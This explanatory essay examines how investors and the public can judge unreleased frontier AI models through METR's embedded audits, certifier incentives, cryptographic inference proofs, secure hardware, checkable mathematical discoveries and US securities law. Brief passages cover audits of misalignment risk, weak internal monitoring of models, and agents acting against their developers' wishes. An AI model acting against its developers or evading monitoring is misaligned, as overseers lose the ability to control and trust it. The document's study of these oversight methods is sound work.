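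### GPT-2, the first Claude and the November 2026 pause

OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared that people would use it to produce convincing fake text. The company had no commercial product at the time and gave up almost no revenue by withholding the model, so a careless company might have done the same to get attention. OpenAI published the full model later that year.

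Anthropic may have lost a great deal of business by delaying its first Claude model, since the delay left the new chatbot market to ChatGPT. Outsiders could not see that loss at the time, so the delay became useful evidence only later, as part of the company's record.

The most recent case began on November 30, 2026, just after the listing, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop releasing new frontier models to the public until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

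Anthropic had already raised its money, so the pause could not have been meant to increase the price of that offering. The pause carries what CSET calls installment costs, which fall due over time. Anthropic can keep selling its existing models, so it loses little until rivals release better ones. It also decides when the filters are good enough, so it can end the pause whenever the losses become uncomfortable. A pause of a few weeks would be easy to explain as publicity or a shortage of chips, but those explanations would not fit a year-long pause during which customers left for better models.

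## What audits, cryptographic proofs and checked discoveries can certify

Anthropic's pause means that outsiders may have to judge its next models without using them. The laboratory can still convince them by having an auditor examine a model, by providing a cryptographic proof of its test results, or by showing them discoveries the model has made that anyone can check.

### Access, time and freedom to publish

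An auditor can say little about an unreleased model without access to it and to the people who built it. The auditor also needs time to test the model, permission to publish unwelcome findings, and some assurance that the laboratory's claims are about the same model.

These conditions can vary a great deal even with one evaluator and one company. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

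METR had much more evidence for its next assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training, headcount and AI use. That is about half a year's work for one person, at a company with thousands of employees.

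Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

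Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators published, to protect their trade secrets. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

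Redactions of trade secrets are probably a bigger problem for investors than for people worried about safety. Anthropic cites computing and training information as examples of what it cannot publish, and an investor would particularly want both.

### What METR saw and the public did not

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

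Anyone who read only the public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. The review let them correct the mistake, but they still couldn't see the examples and had to trust METR's interpretation of them.

Anthropic's private evidence on the speed of its research might have pleased investors more than its public evidence did. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company considered it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.5.

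METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR could not tell whether Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or its models were less tuned to tests than other companies'.

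Faster progress makes the risks more urgent, but it also suggests that the next models will be much better. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. An investor who read that might pay more for the shares.

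The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

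METR's reviews assessed risk and are not valuations. METR did not examine whether customers would pay for the next model, what the model would cost to run, or whether rivals were also speeding up. Earlier in 2026, METR had studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside the companies. A joint assessment like this would help investors much more if it compared capability.

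An auditor can also find plain mistakes. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, but accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any important field. Opus 4.6 had been on public sale for some time by then, so the auditors were relying partly on evidence that only a release provides.

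### How payment affects certifiers

An audit is useful to investors only if the auditor has good reason to report honestly. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a certifier without competitors may earn the most by revealing almost nothing.

Suppose again that laboratories' quality ranges from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and that each laboratory is worth its quality in billions of dollars. A certifier offers to publish a laboratory's exact quality for a fee of $2.5 billion. Under the rule derived earlier for costly disclosure, laboratories with quality above 5 pay the fee and the rest stay silent. The certifier earns an average of $1.25 billion across all laboratories, including those that don't pay, and no other fee would earn it more.

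Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to every laboratory that pays and reveals nothing else. If investors assume that a laboratory without a certificate is worth 0, every laboratory will pay nearly 5 to be valued at the average, 5. The certifier earns almost four times as much as before, and the laboratories give up nearly all their value. Investors learn nothing, because the certificate doesn't distinguish one laboratory from another.

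Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but the history of credit ratings is less encouraging. Investors paid bond rating agencies until about 1970, but since then the companies and banks that issue the bonds have mostly paid them. An issuer can ask several agencies for an opinion and hire the most generous, so a strict agency loses business. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

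In a 2011 paper, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn used the growth of a third credit rating agency, Fitch, to test the effect of competition. As Fitch's market share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. Competition can therefore make certifiers less informative when the party they judge can choose among them.

METR accepts no payment from Anthropic, so it has no fee to lose, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that this is not real independence. Tokens are Anthropic's product, some of METR's funding came through a programme financed by a charity whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, and some of METR's staff have close friends at AI companies. METR also has only about 35 employees. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators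 with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Gyges objects that a bank can't expel its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

The complaint about access is the hardest to answer, because an evaluator that has spent months learning a company's systems would lose most of the benefit of that work if the company shut it out. The other ties matter too, but METR's conduct so far counts against the idea that they control its findings. It has called the evidence in two of Anthropic's reports inadequate and disclosed the extent of the redactions, and a captured evaluator could easily have avoided doing either. However, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, so nobody yet knows what would happen if it didn't.

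Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. It might help if AI laboratories similarly paid into a fund that chose their evaluators, though few organisations have the skills to evaluate a leading AI model.

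### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A dispute in early 2025 showed how undisclosed funding can damage trust in even an honest test. Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult, mostly secret mathematics problems, in November 2024. The best models at the time solved about 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25%, and on the same day Epoch disclosed for the first time that OpenAI had paid for the problems.

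OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to the questions and nearly all the solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them. It also said it was preparing a separate set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, accepted that Epoch should have been more open with the contributors.

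In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got a score of about 10%. The lower score does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, because the released model was different from the one announced in December, OpenAI had probably let the earlier model use more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems. An investor who had relied on the 25% could not tell how much each of these differences mattered. A record of exactly which model had produced the 25% would have removed one of the possible explanations.

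### Proposals for a profession of AI auditors

In 2025, Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed outside reviews of whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks, with more and less demanding versions. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous verification designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors.

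Anthropic and other companies moved partway towards this later in the year by signing a White House accord that commits them to working with independent auditors or evaluators. These proposals and promises concern safety and security, but an auditor could use the same access to certify a commercial claim, such as that a laboratory's best internal model completes at least 60% of a set of programming tasks chosen by the auditor. Investors could use the certificate without learning any trade secrets, and the claim would be narrow enough for another auditor to repeat the test.

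### Proving a test score without revealing the weights

Cryptography can replace some of the trust that an audit requires. A laboratory could prove a test score in the following steps:

1. It computes a short fingerprint of the model's weights and publishes it. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint, and the laboratory can't later find different weights that match it.
2. A tester sends the questions. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the tester also supplies the random numbers, since otherwise the laboratory could run the test many times and keep the luckiest run.
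3. The laboratory runs the model and returns the answers, along with a proof that weights matching the fingerprint produced them.
4. Anyone with the fingerprint, questions, answers and proof can check that they fit together.
5. The tester marks the answers. If the questions have to stay secret, a further proof can cover the marking, so that the public sees only the score.

The proof in step 3 is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. It helps that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying two tables, *A* and *B*, with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ multiplications by the ordinary method. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check a claimed answer, *C*. The checker picks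 a random column of numbers, *r*, and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

This takes only about 3*n*² multiplications. For *n* = 4,096, that is 50 million instead of 69 billion. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number *p*, a wrong answer has at most a 1 in *p* chance of passing. A person checking a secret model can't run this check directly because they don't have the weights. Modern proof systems let the laboratory do a similar check on hidden numbers and show that it passed.

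Until recently, this was too expensive to be practical for large models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a free prototype that the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, whose released version had differed from the one on Chatbot Arena, a difference that published fingerprints would have exposed immediately.

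| Step | FlashProve's performance with Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Preparing the fingerprint | 39 minutes, once per model |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | About 19 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Extra computation | 72 to 94 times normal use |

These figures come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. FlashProve needs about nine seconds, while the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*.

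A laboratory could easily afford to prove its model's answers on a test at 72 times the normal cost of running the model, though no company could afford to serve customers at that cost. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the model writes 10,000 tokens for each. If the time grows in proportion to length, one chip could prove all 5 million tokens in about 13 hours for perhaps $50, and the proofs would take up about 90 gigabytes. Leading models are probably much larger than Maverick, which uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, and long answers may be harder to prove than short ones. But even if the proofs cost a thousand times more, they would cost little compared with a public release.

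FlashProve is still a prototype. Its designers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the method is sound, but they do not guarantee that their paper, the Lean version and the program people run all match, so a person has to compare them. Many commercial tests also let a model search the web or run programs, and a proof about the model alone would not cover what those tools did.

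### Secure hardware

A laboratory can get a similar certificate with much less computation by using a chip with a protected area that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The laboratory loads the model into this area, and the chip computes the fingerprint of the weights and the testing program. It then signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes how to run safety tests this way without showing the laboratory the questions or the tester the weights.

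Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. But anyone who accepts the certificate has to trust the chip. In October 2025, researchers showed with an attack called TEE.fail that a person with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the keys from protected Intel and AMD processors. With those keys, the attacker could also defeat the checks on Nvidia's chips.

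A laboratory has physical access to its own servers, so a sceptical investor should ask for the test to be run in somebody else's building. The chip manufacturer may not be neutral either, since Nvidia owns shares in several of the laboratories whose results its chips would certify. This is a small worry, because Nvidia would risk its whole business by helping one of them cheat, but a zero-knowledge proof avoids the problem altogether.

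### What a valid proof leaves open

Neither method prevents a laboratory from training its model on the test. A "model" that was only a stored list of the 500 correct answers would score 100%, and a proof that it had produced those answers would be valid, because the proof establishes which weights gave the answers but not how the laboratory obtained those weights.

If the laboratory publishes the fingerprint before the tester writes the questions, the model can't have been trained on those questions, though it may have been trained heavily on very similar ones. With an ordinary zero-knowledge proof, the laboratory has to read the questions to run the test, so the tester also needs new ones for the laboratory's next model.

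A laboratory could also publish twenty fingerprints, take the test with all twenty models, and advertise only the best result. Investors should therefore ask how many fingerprints it has published and what happened to the others. A proof also doesn't show whether the test measures useful work. Somebody still has to judge the questions, so these methods will probably work best as tools for auditors. The FlashProve paper, for example, suggests letting evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one customers are getting.

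### Discoveries that anyone can check

A laboratory cannot train a model on the answer to a problem that nobody has solved, so new discoveries have an advantage over every test with known answers, including one with a cryptographic proof.

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. The results came from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in early September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). For about a month, outsiders could therefore check the model's results without being able to use the model. OpenAI released hundreds more AI-generated results on October 6, as Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff noted in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026).

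Each of the ten August results came with a proof in Lean. A small program checks every step, so an investor doesn't have to trust OpenAI, the model or even a mathematician about the logic. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a person must still read the formal statement and decide whether it means what the announcement claims. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a careless translation from English can produce a theorem that is true but doesn't match the original claim.

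Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved ten problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, soon pointed out that the model had found solutions that others had already published (Mentat, *The redemption proof*, 2026). Those solutions could all have passed a proof checker. In May 2026, Bloom and eight other mathematicians confirmed that an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved one of Erdős's conjectures.

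A proof does not show how much people helped the model find it. OpenAI's staff probably did not secretly solve ten problems that specialists had failed to solve for a decade, but they could have suggested the main idea or broken a problem into steps that the model could manage. OpenAI published an account of how each proof came together, but Willison (2026) noted that the model wrote that account from reasoning that OpenAI did not publish. An auditor could check the full records for human help. A system like FlashProve could in principle go further and prove that particular weights produced a solution from particular instructions, so that everybody could see how much help the instructions contained.

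OpenAI called the ten results a "selection" and did not disclose how many problems the model had failed to solve. Suppose it attempted 1,000 problems with a 1% chance of solving each. It would solve about ten, and the public would see the same ten proofs as if it had attempted only twelve. Staged demonstrations have the same problem, but it matters less here because getting ten such results from a weak model would be too expensive. If the model had one chance in a million of solving each problem and every attempt cost $2,000, ten solutions would cost $20 billion on average. Ten deep results therefore show that a model is very capable at its best, although they reveal little about how often it reaches that level.

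Reports differ on what the successes cost. Willison understood OpenAI to have spent less than $2,000 on each result, while The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* gave roughly $2,000 for all ten. The unreported failures matter more than this tenfold difference. If the model solved one problem in a hundred at $2,000 an attempt, each success cost $200,000. That might be a bargain for a drug company with one vital question but very poor value for a customer with a thousand ordinary ones.

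Outsiders can measure a model's success rate if they choose the problems. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians did this with First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own unpublished research. They published the questions and kept the answers encrypted until a deadline, so everyone knew that there were ten questions and that nobody at an AI laboratory had picked them.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

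In a more recent example, Anthropic published four papers on November 30, 2026, the day it announced the pause in releases. They present results that an internal Claude model found in lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack and three support the security of some lattice systems. The proofs are machine-checked in Lean.

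The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problems get larger. Lean can confirm that this is true, but it took a panel of cryptographers to assess whether banks and governments need to replace their encryption. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the attack does not break the current American standards, though it expects the attack to improve. An investor who saw only the proof could have badly overestimated or underestimated its importance.

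Results like these are attractive evidence for a laboratory that has stopped releasing models. They show the public that the unreleased model is good at something very difficult, and they give rivals a few proofs to study instead of unlimited answers to train on. The laboratory gives up far less than it would with a public release, though rivals still learn what is achievable.

Mathematics is also unusual because a model can use a proof checker to test each attempt and keep trying until one succeeds, so a proof is valuable even if it took 99 failures to find. There is no such checker for a lawyer's letter or a summary of a patient's notes. If a model writes 99 bad letters before a good one, a person has to read all hundred. Investors can reasonably treat a model's proof of a famous theorem as evidence that it will do well at other work a computer can check, such as some programming, but they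 need separate evidence for most of the work that businesses pay people to do.

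## How securities law disciplines claims and restricts private previews

Investors rely partly on what a laboratory tells them about work that no proof checker can assess. Those statements can be credible if lying is punished. In the United States, investors and the government can sue a company that lies to sell shares, and its executives can go to prison. Once a laboratory has listed its shares, securities law also limits who may see an unreleased model.

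### How liability makes a false claim expensive

Suppose a weak laboratory worth $4 billion claims to have a model that would make it worth $10 billion, and its owners sell a tenth of the shares for $1 billion. Those shares are worth $400 million, so the owners gain $600 million from the lie. If a court would only make them repay that gain, they would lose nothing by trying. If they have a 30% chance of getting caught, lying loses them money on average only if the penalty on top of repayment exceeds $1.4 billion.

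A strong laboratory can make the same claim without paying damages, because the claim is true. Liability therefore meets Spence's condition without the waste of an expensive signal, as long as courts rarely punish honest companies.

The main anti-fraud provision, Rule 10b-5, covers private funding rounds as well as public trading. It prohibits false statements of material fact, which are facts a reasonable investor would probably consider important. It also prohibits half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. Investors who sue must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss.

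Silence is usually lawful. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under SEC Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements when a company has said nothing. A laboratory can generally keep quiet about a failed training run, but it takes a legal risk if it publicizes five successful runs and omits a sixth that failed.

The rules are stricter when a company sells shares to the public. It must file a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. If that statement contains a material falsehood, Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers recover their losses from the company, even if the falsehood was an honest mistake. Directors and the banks selling the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated properly, so they have a reason to check the company's claims. Suppose a false statement in Anthropic's prospectus accounted for $10 per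 share of a later fall below the $83 offer price. Across the 1.127 billion shares sold, buyers could claim up to $11.3 billion.

A company is strictly liable for false statements in its prospectus, so a specific fact there is more credible than the same fact in a blog post. But that liability also covers honest mistakes. If a laboratory is only 90% sure that its model is the best at programming, its lawyers will probably advise it to leave the claim out, and investors may learn less from the prospectus than the laboratory could have told them.

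### Praise, opinions and forecasts

Courts treat vague praise, such as "our models are world-class", as puffery that no reasonable investor would rely on. Opinions get less protection. Under the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision (2015), a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. A laboratory that writes "we believe our model is the best available" could mislead investors if it omits that a rival's model did better in its own tests.

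Forecasts matter most because investors are mainly paying for future models. A 1995 law shields listed companies from investors' lawsuits over forecasts if the forecasts include meaningful warnings, or if the investors cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false. The law does not cover forecasts made by private companies or in initial public offerings, though courts give some weight to warnings there too. A laboratory therefore faces less legal risk if it predicts on a shareholder call a few months after listing that its next model will lead the field than if it makes the same prediction in its prospectus, so investors should trust the later prediction less.

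### Enforcement over false AI claims

| Case | Claim | Truth | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser, 2024 | It used machine learning on clients' spending and social media data to choose investments | It had not built the system it described | $225,000 |
| Presto Automation, listed restaurant technology company, 2025 | Its AI took drive-through orders without human help | Most orders needed human intervention | An order to stop, with no fine |
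| Paul Roberts, former chief executive of the advertising company Kubient, 2024–25 | The company's AI tool had detected fraud in tests on customers' data | The company had not carried out the tests | A year and a day in prison |

*The first two are settlements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Roberts pleaded guilty in a criminal case.*

Kubient's case is the closest to this subject because the company used a fictitious private test of its tool to sell shares. It reported about $1.3 million of revenue from the supposed test and raised more than $33 million in two public offerings. Investors could not try the tool on the same data, and the revenue seemed to confirm that the tool worked.

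Private investors have less information to rely on, and public use of a service can show that it works without showing that AI is doing the work. In April 2025, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with misleading investors who had put in more than $42 million. According to the indictment, Saniger told them that AI completed users' purchases when contractors were completing them by hand. Nate's app was open to the public, but customers saw only that their orders arrived.

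These fines are far too small to deter a laboratory with billions to gain, so any deterrence must come mainly from prison, investors' lawsuits and lost reputation. All four cases also concerned fairly crude claims. A regulator would find it much harder to prosecute a laboratory that reported a real score from a favourable test set-up, especially if it described the set-up in a footnote.

### Regulation FD

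A private laboratory can show an unreleased model to one fund and refuse another, but a listed American company has less freedom under Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000. The rule applies when the company's senior officials, or staff who regularly deal with investors, give material non-public information to brokers, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it. The company must tell the public at the same time if the disclosure was intentional, and generally within about a day if it was accidental.

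A demonstration can convey material information even if nobody states a figure. If a fund's engineers test an unreleased model for an afternoon and find it far better than anything on sale, they have probably learned something that would move the share price. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, put Anthropic's value at $1.5 trillion, so even a 3% change would amount to $45 billion.

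The regulation makes an exception for people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. But anyone who signs such an agreement and then trades on the information risks an insider-trading case. The limits of this liability are not entirely settled, and most funds avoid the question by not trading. In 2009, a judge dismissed the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban, reasoning that a promise of confidentiality did not amount to a promise not to trade. An appeals court revived the case, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013.

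| Who tries the unreleased model | Private laboratory | Listed laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Fund without a confidentiality agreement | Allowed | Only if the public gets the same information at once |
| Fund with an agreement | Allowed | Allowed, but the fund should not trade on what it learns |
| Customer or supplier, for its own work | Allowed | Usually allowed, with the same limit on trading if it has promised confidentiality |

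*Assumes that the test reveals something material.*

A ban on trading has little effect on a venture fund that could not sell its shares for years anyway. But a hedge fund that accepts a preview in September of a model due in December may be unable to sell if the market crashes in between, so many hedge funds would rather not see the model early.

A listed laboratory can still use private evidence to sell new shares directly to a few large investors. The investors sign an agreement, see the model and buy from the laboratory, which already knows everything they have learned. They usually insist that the laboratory publish the important facts when it announces the deal, so that they can trade again. The public then gets a statement about the model but no chance to test it.

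Regulation FD does not generally cover ordinary dealings with customers and suppliers, so a bank can test an unreleased model before deciding whether to buy it. Difficulties arise when a partner also owns shares, as several companies that tested Mythos Preview now do. Anthropic has a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners", and these generally convert to ordinary shares when the partner sells them to an outsider. A chipmaker whose engineers are testing Anthropic's next model would be wise to keep those engineers separate from whoever manages its investments.

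The regulation enforces equal access only weakly. Investors cannot sue over a breach of Regulation FD alone, and AT&T paid $6.25 million in 2022 to settle a case over sales figures that its executives had given to analysts. The regulation also does not cover every competitor. OpenAI was still private in December 2026, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected it to list in 2027. Until it lists, it can give investors private previews that Anthropic cannot. Regulation FD also exempts most foreign companies, so it does not bind Zhipu or MiniMax.

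### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic gave the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1, 2026. Its announcement left the price and number of shares open, since US law restricts what a company may say to promote an offering at that stage. The company could still launch products as usual, and The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* noted how soon the model's release came after the draft was submitted.

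Dianne Penn of Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that early customers were getting more for their money. The claim was too vague to create much legal risk, but customers could test it. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, so it was cheaper for a given task only if it used less than half as many tokens.

Anthropic published the prospectus on October 26 and amended it on November 2. On November 18, the SEC declared the registration effective and Anthropic set the price for 980 million shares (Anthropic, 2026). Trading was due to begin the next day, and the company was listed by December 2026. The banks had an option to buy another 147 million shares, which they must have used in full, since the two figures add up to the 1.127 billion shares sold.

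Those shares brought in $93.5 billion at $83 each, so the private placement accounted for about $26 billion of the $119.5 billion total. Section 11 protects people who buy registered shares, so buyers in the placement had to rely on the anti-fraud rules and their own contracts. The large technology companies among them therefore had weaker legal protection than ordinary shareholders, but were much better able to judge the models.

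#### Claims about current and unreleased models

Anthropic's S-1 devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Some of these warnings are also claims about capability. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its best models have shown "capabilities that could provide meaningful assistance to malicious actors" developing weapons. Nolan quotes another statement, that Anthropic's models "write a large and growing share of our code and increasingly perform our research".

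The State of AI, a commentary site, argued that such candour would have legal consequences in a prospectus, because a company can be held liable for what it says there. This applies to statements about the present, such as how much code the models write, but much less to warnings about what might happen. Investors who lose money can sue over a risk that the company left out, but hardly over one that never materialised, so lawyers have good reason to add more warnings. The length of the risk section is therefore poor evidence of how powerful or dangerous the models are.

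An investor can test the released models but cannot check from outside how much research the unreleased ones do. Anthropic described its unreleased Model 2 in an August risk report, but that report was not part of the registration statement, so Section 11 does not cover the description. Even Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration in development "until after it has occurred", according to a company warning quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026).

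#### Limited access and the risk of falling behind

Carpenter also quotes a warning that poor control of these risks could harm "our ability to deploy the most advanced, capable, and useful AI models". Shareholders would have little power to force a release. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh their financial interests against its mission and the people it affects. Its founders also control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

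Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Twelve days after pricing the shares, Anthropic announced its training delay and its pause in releases. A prospectus must be accurate when the registration takes effect, so a later change of plan does not make it false. If Anthropic had already decided on the pause by November 18, shareholders could argue that it should have told them, but outsiders cannot check the timing of an internal decision without a lawsuit.

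Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's central plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if this failed. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, listed rivals catching up, falling prices and rising bills as the three threats to the company. An admission that the business depends on an unfinished research project is more informative than general praise of the models, but investors can't judge from it how close Anthropic is to succeeding.

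#### What the accounts show

Before October, much of the information about Anthropic that carried legal accountability came from other companies. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, none of them filed by Anthropic. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* listed what investors still lacked, including audited earnings, profit margins, cash flow and the share of revenue from the largest customers.

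Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, had predicted in September that Anthropic would let the press call it profitable but never make the claim in writing. Its filing did claim a profit, but it also reported a loss. Articles quoted by Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, give an "adjusted" operating profit of $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026 and an operating loss of $693 million under standard accounting. SEC rules require a company that uses an adjusted figure in a filing to show the standard one at least as prominently and explain the difference, but a company briefing journalists can leave the standard figure out.

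The first version of the prospectus gave third-quarter revenue only as a multiple, 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, calculated this as about $16.9 billion and noted that, for the first time, revenue had grown by fewer dollars than in the quarter before. Marcus (2026), in *What Anthropic left out of their draft S-1*, treated the omission as a warning sign. Mowshowitz thought 26 days was too short to prepare full accounts.

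Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirmed the estimate a week later. Revenue for the first nine months was $33.24 billion, according to the coverage Tsai quotes. Subtracting $16.3 billion for the first half leaves $16.9 billion for the third quarter. The multiple was therefore accurate, though few ordinary investors would have worked it out. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had returned to an operating loss.

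### Releases and revenue after a listing

A fund can pay for a listed laboratory's released model, run 10,000 tests, keep the results to itself and immediately buy or sell the laboratory's shares. Its findings are not inside information, because anyone could have run the tests. The fund could not do this with a private preview. A listing therefore gives expert investors more reason to study released models, and their trades make the share price reflect some of what they learn. This makes public releases more valuable as evidence.

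Regulation FD requires equal access to information but not to models. A laboratory could satisfy the regulation by publishing an auditor's findings about an unreleased model, without letting anyone else try the model.

The opposing view is that revenue matters more than releases once investors can see proper accounts. PitchBook (2026) argued before the listing that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to 12 months, while the cost of switching suppliers lasts. It considered Anthropic's programming product, Claude Code, a better defence against competitors than any benchmark score, because large companies had built it into their systems.

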